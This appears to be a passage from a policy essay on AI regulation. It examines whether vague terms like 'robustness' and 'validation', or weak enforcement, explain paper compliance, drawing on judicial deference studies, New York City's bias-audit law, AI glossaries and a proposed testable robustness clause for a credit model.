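*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that US federal judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures in this way. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined whether employers won more often when judges did so. It sampled every fiftieth decision from about 51,000 discrimination rulings by federal district and appeals courts between 1965 and 1999, for a total of 1,024 opinions. Trained law students recorded how the judges treated 45 types of structure.

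The researchers counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge used it as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, called it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not, or relied on it after acknowledging that it was flawed. In one of their examples, a harassment case from 2000, the employer's policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She argued that these flaws made the policy useless. The court ruled for the employer and said that "any reasonable policy will do".

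Deference appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Deference also went with victories for employers. Employees won at least something in 43% of the cases. In the researchers' statistical model, each structure that a judge deferred to multiplied the odds of such a win by

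e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.33.

An employee who otherwise had a 43% chance would have a chance of about 20%. If the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would be about 19%, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much.

Deference may not have changed the outcomes, because a judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the grievance procedure to make the ruling look better. Krieger and colleagues could not observe the judges' reasoning directly, but they give two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole association. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also about as strong in a subset of 450 opinions on whether to decide a case without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. They add that either way, employers learn from the published rulings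 that an ineffective policy will protect them.

Some compliance structures do change outcomes. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring and promotion goals that employers had to answer for increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and similar programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. For AI, this suggests that a quality management system could protect people if somebody in the firm has to answer for measured results, and might do very little otherwise.

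Edelman's evidence supports the premise about checkers, at least for vague laws. It gives much less support to the idea that professional vocabularies are the cause. Employers were able to choose measures that suited them because the law was ambiguous, not because personnel managers and judges were working from rival technical definitions of discrimination.

The opinions also end in 1999, and many of them depended on an employer's intent, which a judge cannot observe. An authority with access to the system can test some kinds of robustness directly, but one that receives only the lender's policies and reports is in much the same position as Edelman's judges.

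### A hiring law that defines its audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines its required audit in far more detail than the AI Act defines robustness. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The rules require the auditor to calculate the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores candidates, the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, the same comparison that the federal guidelines on hiring tests use.

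If undefined words were the main cause of paper compliance, this law should have fared better than most. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined compliance a few months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

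The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. They may not use an automated tool, or may use one that the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Of 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have avoided automated tools so that it would not apply. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. The sample came largely from firms that recruit Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

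Employers have so much discretion because coverage depends on how they use a tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If the lender gives the tool's score a weight of 50% and the interview 30%, it needs an audit, but it wouldn't need one if it used the same software and changed the weights to 35% and 40%. The rule is fairly exact, but candidates never see these weights, and only the employer knows the facts needed to apply it.

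### Why the published results looked good

Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above the four-fifths level in those federal guidelines, but this may not mean that the tools treat groups fairly. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

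The law gives employers a reason to do this. It sets no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.6 is not a breach, but publishing that ratio could help someone bring a discrimination claim. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 30 employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, 97% of the published audits will look good even though 40% of the audited tools did badly.

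The audits that employers did publish had other weaknesses. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Many of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, combined data from several sources without explaining how, or used measures that did not match the way employers use the tools.

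Missing data can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 300 men and 78 of 300 women, while another 400 applicants have not stated their sex. The published ratio is the women's rate of 26% divided by the men's rate of 30%, or 0.87. If the tool selected 60 of 150 men and 30 of 250 women among those 400, the true rates are 19.6% for women and 33.3% for men, and the ratio is 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could fall below four fifths once applicants with missing data were taken into account.

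The rule on scoring tools has a different fault. Suppose the lender's tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 255 of the men and 245 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96, which looks excellent. But the lender interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, so women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The auditor has followed the definition exactly, and everyone agrees on what it means, but scoring above the median does not decide who gets the job.

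The law's wording is therefore partly at fault, though not because different professions read it differently. The calculation is fixed, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and examined the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline were misdirected and never reached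 the department.

The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office.

Both teams had the same law, rules and documents, but one found far more problems than the other. This is the best evidence here that enforcement can fail without any mismatch in wording. It would be stronger if several other reviewers had found the same 17 problems, since two teams might also disagree because a rule is unclear. The findings also concern only compliance with the law's formal duties. Correcting all 17 problems would give the public better audits, but an employer could still lawfully publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool.

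Clearer technical vocabulary would therefore not remove several causes of New York's experience. Employers could keep a tool outside the law by adjusting how much weight they gave it, they had a financial reason not to publish, and the department seldom noticed noncompliance. Other cases have similar causes. JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved the London Whale model despite adequate guidance on validation, and a lender that chooses the more convenient comparison for a refusal letter may understand the applicant's interests very well.

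### Vagueness as the price of agreement

Legislators may also leave a word vague on purpose. If one group wants AI systems to withstand a severe recession and another fears the cost, both can vote for an "appropriate level" of robustness and leave a standards committee to decide what that means. The committee also works by consensus and may pass the choice on to developers, as the draft ISO/IEC standard does by letting them set their own thresholds. Everyone involved may have understood the disagreement and preferred not to settle it, even if it looks to outsiders like a misunderstanding between professions.

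Some evidence suggests that gaps in Local Law 144 came from bargaining rather than mismatched vocabulary. In research on public comments about the law's rules, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and others found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools the law covers. Lobbying also contributed to the law's omission of disability, pregnancy and age. A shared glossary would not have closed these gaps, because some of the people negotiating the law wanted them.

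Deliberate vagueness is hard to prove, since few negotiators announce it. The case for it is stronger if the drafting history shows that someone proposed an exact definition and others rejected it. Without such records, the vagueness could also be due to haste or confusion.

### Three replies to the argument

Lawyers might object that courts do not have to adopt an engineer's definition. Under purposive interpretation, a judge chooses a reading that serves the provision's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice did this when it held that "meaningful information" must help people contest automated decisions, so a formula they could not understand did not qualify. A lender that cited a test on altered pixels as evidence of robustness would probably not persuade a court. The Commission took a similar approach when it compared the objectives of ISO/IEC 42001, as well as its terms, with those of the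 AI Act.

This is a good reply to the claim that technical meanings automatically displace legal ones, but it describes people's day-to-day protection less well, because a court can interpret a word only if someone brings a case. Krieger and colleagues note that most discrimination charges never lead to a judicial opinion, and their results show that judges applying a broad law can still accept a policy that does not work. Judges can also do less with purposive interpretation when the text is exact. A judge who believed that Local Law 144 aimed to reduce discrimination would still struggle to impose a pass mark that the city never adopted.

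A supervisor might reply that documents are only the start of an inspection. The Comptroller's audit partly supports this, since the auditors found many more problems by reading the same papers more carefully. But careful reading cannot reveal the sex of 400 applicants who never stated it, or how much weight an employer gives to a score. For that, the department needs to question employers and see the tools in use. It has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations where appropriate, along with most of the Comptroller's other recommendations. Whether supervisors can investigate beyond documents depends on their powers, staff and willingness, and New York's department made little use of what it had.

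The third reply is that a loosely worded rule can still apply when technology changes. Local Law 144 supports this reply, because its fixed calculations treat all scoring tools alike, whether an employer interviews half the candidates or one in 20. The city would have to change its rules to correct this. A duty to measure bias "in a way that reflects how the employer uses the tool" would have covered both cases and any tool invented later.

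But loose wording works only if someone fills in the detail, which is why Tamponi and colleagues feared superficial compliance with very general standards. The Commission's checklist points to a broad statute supported by a standard that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The case for leaving "robust" undefined is therefore much stronger in an Act of Parliament or an EU regulation than in a technical standard or a lender's own test plan.

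### Telling a fault of wording from a fault of enforcement

An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would prepare files on a credit system with a planted fault, such as the one that fails Irish borrowers, and ask 400 trained assessors whether the system complies. Half would apply a rule that only requires the system to be "robust", and half a rule that lists the conditions and the acceptable loss. Within each half, 100 assessors would see only the documents and 100 could also run the system. The share of each group that wrongly accepts the system might follow one of these invented patterns.

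| Rule and type of check | Wording is the main fault | Checking is the main fault | Both need fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined, documents only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Defined, documents only | 20% | 60% | 55% |
| Undefined, with access to the system | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Defined, with access to the system | 20% | 20% | 15% |

A fall from 60% to 20% would be far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is only about six percentage points. Researchers could recruit the assessors from different professions and record which tests they considered relevant. That would also show whether people default to their own community's meaning, the premise with the least direct evidence. Researchers would learn little about commercial incentives from the experiment, because its assessors have no client to please. Investigators would need firms' internal records to study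 those incentives. An email in which staff discuss the legislators' intended meaning and then choose an easier test would suggest that incentives were the cause, while one that shows no awareness of any other meaning would suggest that vocabulary was.

Changes in real enforcement can also help. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department has more money and staff and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement. If the published bias audits improve while Local Law 144 keeps its wording, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. If inspectors visit many more employers and still find that the law does not cover most of them, its definition of coverage is the more likely cause. Researchers would first have to confirm that the new effort reaches hiring tools, because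 the department also enforces many other laws.

The opposite comparison, with new words and unchanged enforcement, may become possible in the EU. Once the Commission cites a robustness standard, researchers could compare systems that the same authority assessed before and after. A new standard will almost certainly change the paperwork, so to learn whether people are better protected, researchers would have to measure what happens to applicants or patients. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, though such a study could easily miss the candidates whom a tool rejected.

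## Attempts to repair the vocabulary

Regulators, journal editors and industry groups have tried to make wording clearer by agreeing on definitions, avoiding ambiguous words, and naming specific tests instead of using adjectives such as "robust". Clearer wording costs less than hiring inspectors, but it cannot replace competent checking.

### Shared glossaries

A glossary works if the person who writes a requirement and the person who applies it both use its definitions. Suppose the invented lender buys a model from a vendor whose contract promises that it has "validated" the product. If the contract adopts a glossary that defines validation as evidence of fitness for the intended use, tuning the model on held-out data isn't enough to keep that promise. Without the glossary in the contract, the vendor can still argue that "validated" has its machine learning meaning.

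In 2023, European and American experts agreed on definitions of 65 terms in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For "model validation", the American candidate was "processes and activities intended to verify that models are performing as expected". The experts took it from a software company, but SR 11-7, the old US bank guidance, used the same words. They chose the ISO definition instead, which requires evidence of fitness for an intended use. They therefore adopted the engineers' meaning, which bank reviewers were not obliged to use.

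The experts set aside 41 terms that legislators or other institutions were still defining, to avoid interfering with that work. The list includes "testing data", "model risk management" and "validation", although the same document also defines "validation". The first edition says the definitions of these terms were fixed or could not be changed for the time being. In the second edition, published in 2024, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council gives nearly the opposite reason, that the terms had no fixed definition.

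The second edition added 13 terms and amended 24, but validation, robustness and explainability are not among them. Its new entry on loss functions uses "validation" in the machine learning sense ("validation set of examples"), so the terminology now uses the word in two senses but defines only one.

The experts had invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, because people may also ignore entries that don't interest them. The experts also discarded comments on pending terms, so they may have discarded objections to the definition of "validation".

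By contrast, the glossary from the US standards agency NIST is meant to make people aware of the different meanings a term can have, rather than to "declare one specific meaning" (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*). Of its 511 terms, 218 have at least two definitions.

| Word | EU-US terminology | NIST's glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use are fulfilled" | Four definitions: three similar to the EU-US one, and one about monitoring how statisticians compile their figures |
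| Robustness | Maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", and also taking account of the social setting | Two definitions: the same phrase about circumstances, and one that expressly includes unseen, noisy or manipulated data |
| Explainability | No entry of its own | Four definitions, which range from reasonable understanding of a system to reasons that reflect how it produced an output |

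None of NIST's four definitions of "validation" covers tuning a model, which is the meaning that caused the confusion in medical devices. The definitions of "explainability" differ in what they require. One, from the OCC, concerns how far people reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes. A bank might meet it by training its reviewers in how the model generally behaves. Another, from a US national security commission, requires evidence or reasons for the system's output that reflect how the system generated it. General training would not provide these.

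A careful reader who sees several definitions listed will know to ask which one applies, but a lender that wants the easiest one can pick it and cite NIST as its authority. On its *Glossary* page, NIST still presents the list as a trial version and says a final one will follow.

Labelling each definition by field would help more. The US military's AI office, CDAO, defines "agent" separately for AI in general, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large language models. The lender's data scientists could learn from a similar entry for "validation" that bank reviewers use the word differently.

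On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released an AI Lexicon for the financial industry because inconsistent terminology had made AI harder to govern and oversee, according to the department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that officials and industry representatives drew the definitions from academic publications, government documents and existing standards.

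The law firm ZwillGen notes in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that the Lexicon is optional and does not control how laws, supervisory statements or private contracts are interpreted. So when the bank agencies left "interpretability measures" undefined in SR 26-2 two months later, a bank could not use the Lexicon to settle the term's meaning. ZwillGen still expects firms to cite the Lexicon as evidence of reasonable practice.

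Other organisations have borrowed from these lists or started their own. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, uses US government or other consensus definitions where they exist. Oregon's legislature set up the Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 to identify AI terms and definitions. HITRUST's *Glossary additions*, for a security certification scheme, takes many definitions from NIST and alters some slightly. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* gives a basic and an advanced definition of each term.

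These efforts show that people find glossaries useful when they draft documents. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these glossaries changed how developers test systems or how examiners judge them. The growing number of glossaries could add to the confusion, since a vendor that sells to both banks and hospitals now has two sector glossaries to consult.

### Dropping the disputed word

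In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out whether a disagreement is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and look for a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they cannot find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose a data scientist at the lender says her team has validated the model, and a bank reviewer denies it. They agree to stop using the word "validate". The data scientist says her team compared 100 candidate models on held-out records and tested the best one once on new records. The reviewer says nobody outside the team has examined the design. If each accepts the other's statement and they have nothing left to argue about, they disagreed only about the word.

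But the reviewer may also say that the lender should not launch the model until an outsider has examined it, and the data scientist may disagree. A glossary cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how much checking a bank needs. Chalmers also accepts that some concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", may be too basic to express in simpler terms. In such cases people may run out of other words before they can tell whether they really disagree.

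The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* is for researchers reporting studies of AI in medical imaging. In its update, Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024) call "validation" ambiguous and discourage its use. They recommend "internal testing" for tests on a held-out part of the original data, and "external testing" for tests on completely separate data, such as another hospital's. For the step that machine learning calls validation, they suggest "tuning" or "model optimization", because doctors may think "validation" means checking a model against the truth.

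In 2022 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which FDA belongs, published N67, a list of key terms for devices that use machine learning. FDA's draft guidance cites it on "validation". The forum's documents do not bind its members, so a company that sells in several countries may still have to change its terms from one application to the next.

New terms can be ambiguous too. Under CLAIM, "internal testing" means testing the finished model on held-out data. But according to FDA's draft, developers often use the same phrase for evaluating a model while they tune it. If a manufacturer follows CLAIM in a journal article and then repeats the phrase to FDA, the agency could mistake the manufacturer's best evidence for a development score. "Tuning" is a safer replacement because it has no common second meaning in this field.

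Some papers also still use "validation" despite the CLAIM update's advice against it. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* finds that the studies it covers followed 73.3% of CLAIM on average, but it also reports that none performed "external validation", the kind of phrase the update discourages. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes CLAIM itself as a checklist for development and "validation studies". Two articles cannot show how common this is, but researchers could find out fairly easily by counting how often imaging papers used the word before and after the update.

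Habit is one obstacle to replacing these terms, since textbooks teach cross-validation and popular software uses "validation" in function names. Law is a more serious obstacle. An authority that enforces Article 15 of the AI Act cannot stop using "robustness", because it has to decide which systems meet a requirement that uses the word. Legislators can choose a different word only before they pass the law or when they amend it.

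### Replacing the adjective with a test

Legislators or a standards committee could instead write down the test they want a system to pass. Elham Tabassi, a NIST official who also worked on the EU-US terminology, has argued that "aspirational" principles need translating into "clear, implementable and testable" requirements, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST artificial intelligence work aims to create taxonomy for establishing trust* (2024).

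Suppose a rule requires only that "the lender's credit system must be appropriately robust". A specific version might read as follows.

| Part of the clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Object | The complete system, including its data feeds and cut-off |
| Condition A | Loans from the latest year for which two years of repayment results exist |
| Condition B | The same loans, with typing errors in 2% of numerical fields |
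| Condition C | The same loans, with the missed-payments field blank in 20% of cases |
| Condition D | Loans that borrowers were repaying when unemployment rose by at least three percentage points within a year |
| Measure | The number who defaulted within two years among 1,000 borrowers whom the system would approve, counted separately for the US and Ireland |
| Threshold | At most 40 defaults under condition A, and at most 60 under each of the others |
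| Assessor | Someone with no stake in the system, whom the authority approves and who selects the loans |
| Consequence | After a failure, the lender may not use the system in that country until it passes on new loans |

Under the vague rule, the lender could submit a report on typing errors and argue that its system was appropriately robust. The specific clause would block the model that failed Irish borrowers, because they defaulted on 110 of every 1,000 loans and the limit is 40. Before building the system, the lender would also know what the assessor would look for.

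The clause can also expose missing evidence. If the lender has no Irish loans from a period of rising unemployment, it cannot complete condition D and would have to obtain records from another lender or ask the authority to accept a simulation. Under the vague rule, the authority might never notice the gap.

Another advantage of the numbers is that people can criticize them. A consumer group can argue that 60 defaults per 1,000 loans is too many, but would struggle to object to "appropriate". Using numbers may also prevent agreement, because negotiators who accepted "appropriate" to postpone a decision about cost would have to settle on a figure.

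The clause is easier to game in some ways. It counts only borrowers whom the system approves, so the lender can pass by refusing more people. Suppose the system approves 1,000 people under condition D and 75 default. If the lender instead approves only the safer half, of whom 25 default, the rate falls from 7.5% to 5%, which is within the limit. But 450 of the 500 people it now refuses would have repaid. A second limit, on wrong refusals, would catch this among past borrowers, but the lender has no repayment records for people it never lent to.

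The lender could also keep trying. If the true default rate under one condition is 6.5%, the system should fail, but in a sample of 1,000 loans it has about a 28% chance of producing 60 defaults or fewer. With three attempts on independent samples, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%.

The authority could prevent this by counting all the attempts together. On 3,000 loans with the same true default rate, the chance of 180 or fewer defaults is only about 14%.

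A lender might also prepare only for the listed conditions, training its model on records with typing errors and blank fields while ignoring a feed that reports some incomes in the wrong currency. New York's hiring law has the same weakness, because auditors can calculate its prescribed ratio correctly and still miss the applicants who matter.

The best protection is probably to keep the general duty alongside the test. The system would still have to be robust for its intended purpose, and passing the test would be evidence of robustness only under the four conditions. The authority could also let the assessor add one relevant condition without advance notice. Both measures would bring back some uncertainty for the lender, but much less than under the original wording.

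Explainability is harder to rewrite in this way. A clause could require that no more than two of 100 randomly chosen refusal letters contain a reason that an examiner finds to be false, but it would first have to define a false reason. For the scorecard whose principal reasons depend on the comparison group, the drafters would have to choose one of the two methods the CFPB accepts or let lenders keep choosing.

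### Translation

Even when people agree on an English word, its official translation may differ from the word specialists use in their own language. The EU publishes the AI Act in 24 languages, all equally authoritative. The Spanish version of Article 15 uses *precisión* for accuracy and *solidez* for robustness, although Spanish-speaking engineers commonly say *robustez*.

*Precisión* is the more troublesome word, because machine learning researchers also use it for precision. For the lender, precision is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Before the economy changed, the lender's model classified 94% of applicants correctly, but only 40 of the 90 people it refused would have defaulted, so its precision was 44%. If a Spanish document gives a figure for *precisión* without defining the term, the figure could be either accuracy or precision.

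The robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, has a glossary of about 13 pages and an appendix of "Critical Translations" between English and Spanish. In the guide's English translation, the example about detecting false reports uses both "reports" and "complaints" for the same documents, so a reader could mistake them for two kinds of document. The slip does little harm in that example, but in a test specification it could change which cases a provider collects.

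A bilingual list can pair terms that impose different requirements. For example, a Spanish provider may read *solidez* in the law and *robustez* in a translated technical standard, and wonder whether they are separate duties. When language versions of an EU law diverge, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the provision's purpose. This can settle a dispute, but usually years after a provider had to choose its tests.

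### The case against a single vocabulary

Groups can often cooperate without agreeing on what their shared words mean. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer (1989) studied how a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, worked in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution, its patron and many amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. All of them worked with the same specimens and maps. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that different groups can use for their own purposes while still recognising them as the same.

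A validation file could serve this purpose at the lender. The data scientists would use it to compare models, the bank reviewers to challenge the design, and the Irish authority to check how well the model performs for its intended purpose. Each group could keep its own meaning of "validation" if the file recorded the data used, the date and the reviewers for each test.

The museum's director also gave collectors strict instructions for preserving specimens and recording where and when they found them. Without those records, the specimens would have had little scientific value. Star and Griesemer's account therefore supports both different uses of a shared object and exact rules about what people must record.

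Another objection is that some words have no neutral definition to agree on. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". People use them to praise something complex, and they disagree about which of its features matter most. Each side can give good reasons for its use, and the dispute continues even when the sides understand each other. If Gallie is right, an official definition of such a word would only adopt one side's use.

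Gallie's argument doesn't apply to "validation data". Machine learning researchers and the FDA use the term for different sets of records, and either could adopt another term without giving up anything they value. The argument partly applies to "robust", because engineers can agree on how to measure a fall in accuracy and still disagree about how large a fall is acceptable. It fits a "meaningful" explanation better. An applicant may care most about challenging a refusal and a lender about describing its model correctly, and neither is misusing the word.

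A common definition can also spread a mistake. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), which ends with an essay on when not to define AI, points out that lawmakers often reuse legal definitions, which then affect enforcement. If several legislatures copied a definition of robustness that covered only altered inputs, all of them could overlook a change in the mix of applicants. If they wrote separate definitions, one of them might notice the omission and the others could learn from it. But someone would have to compare the results, and in the meantime a firm operating in all those places would have to pay for several sets of tests.
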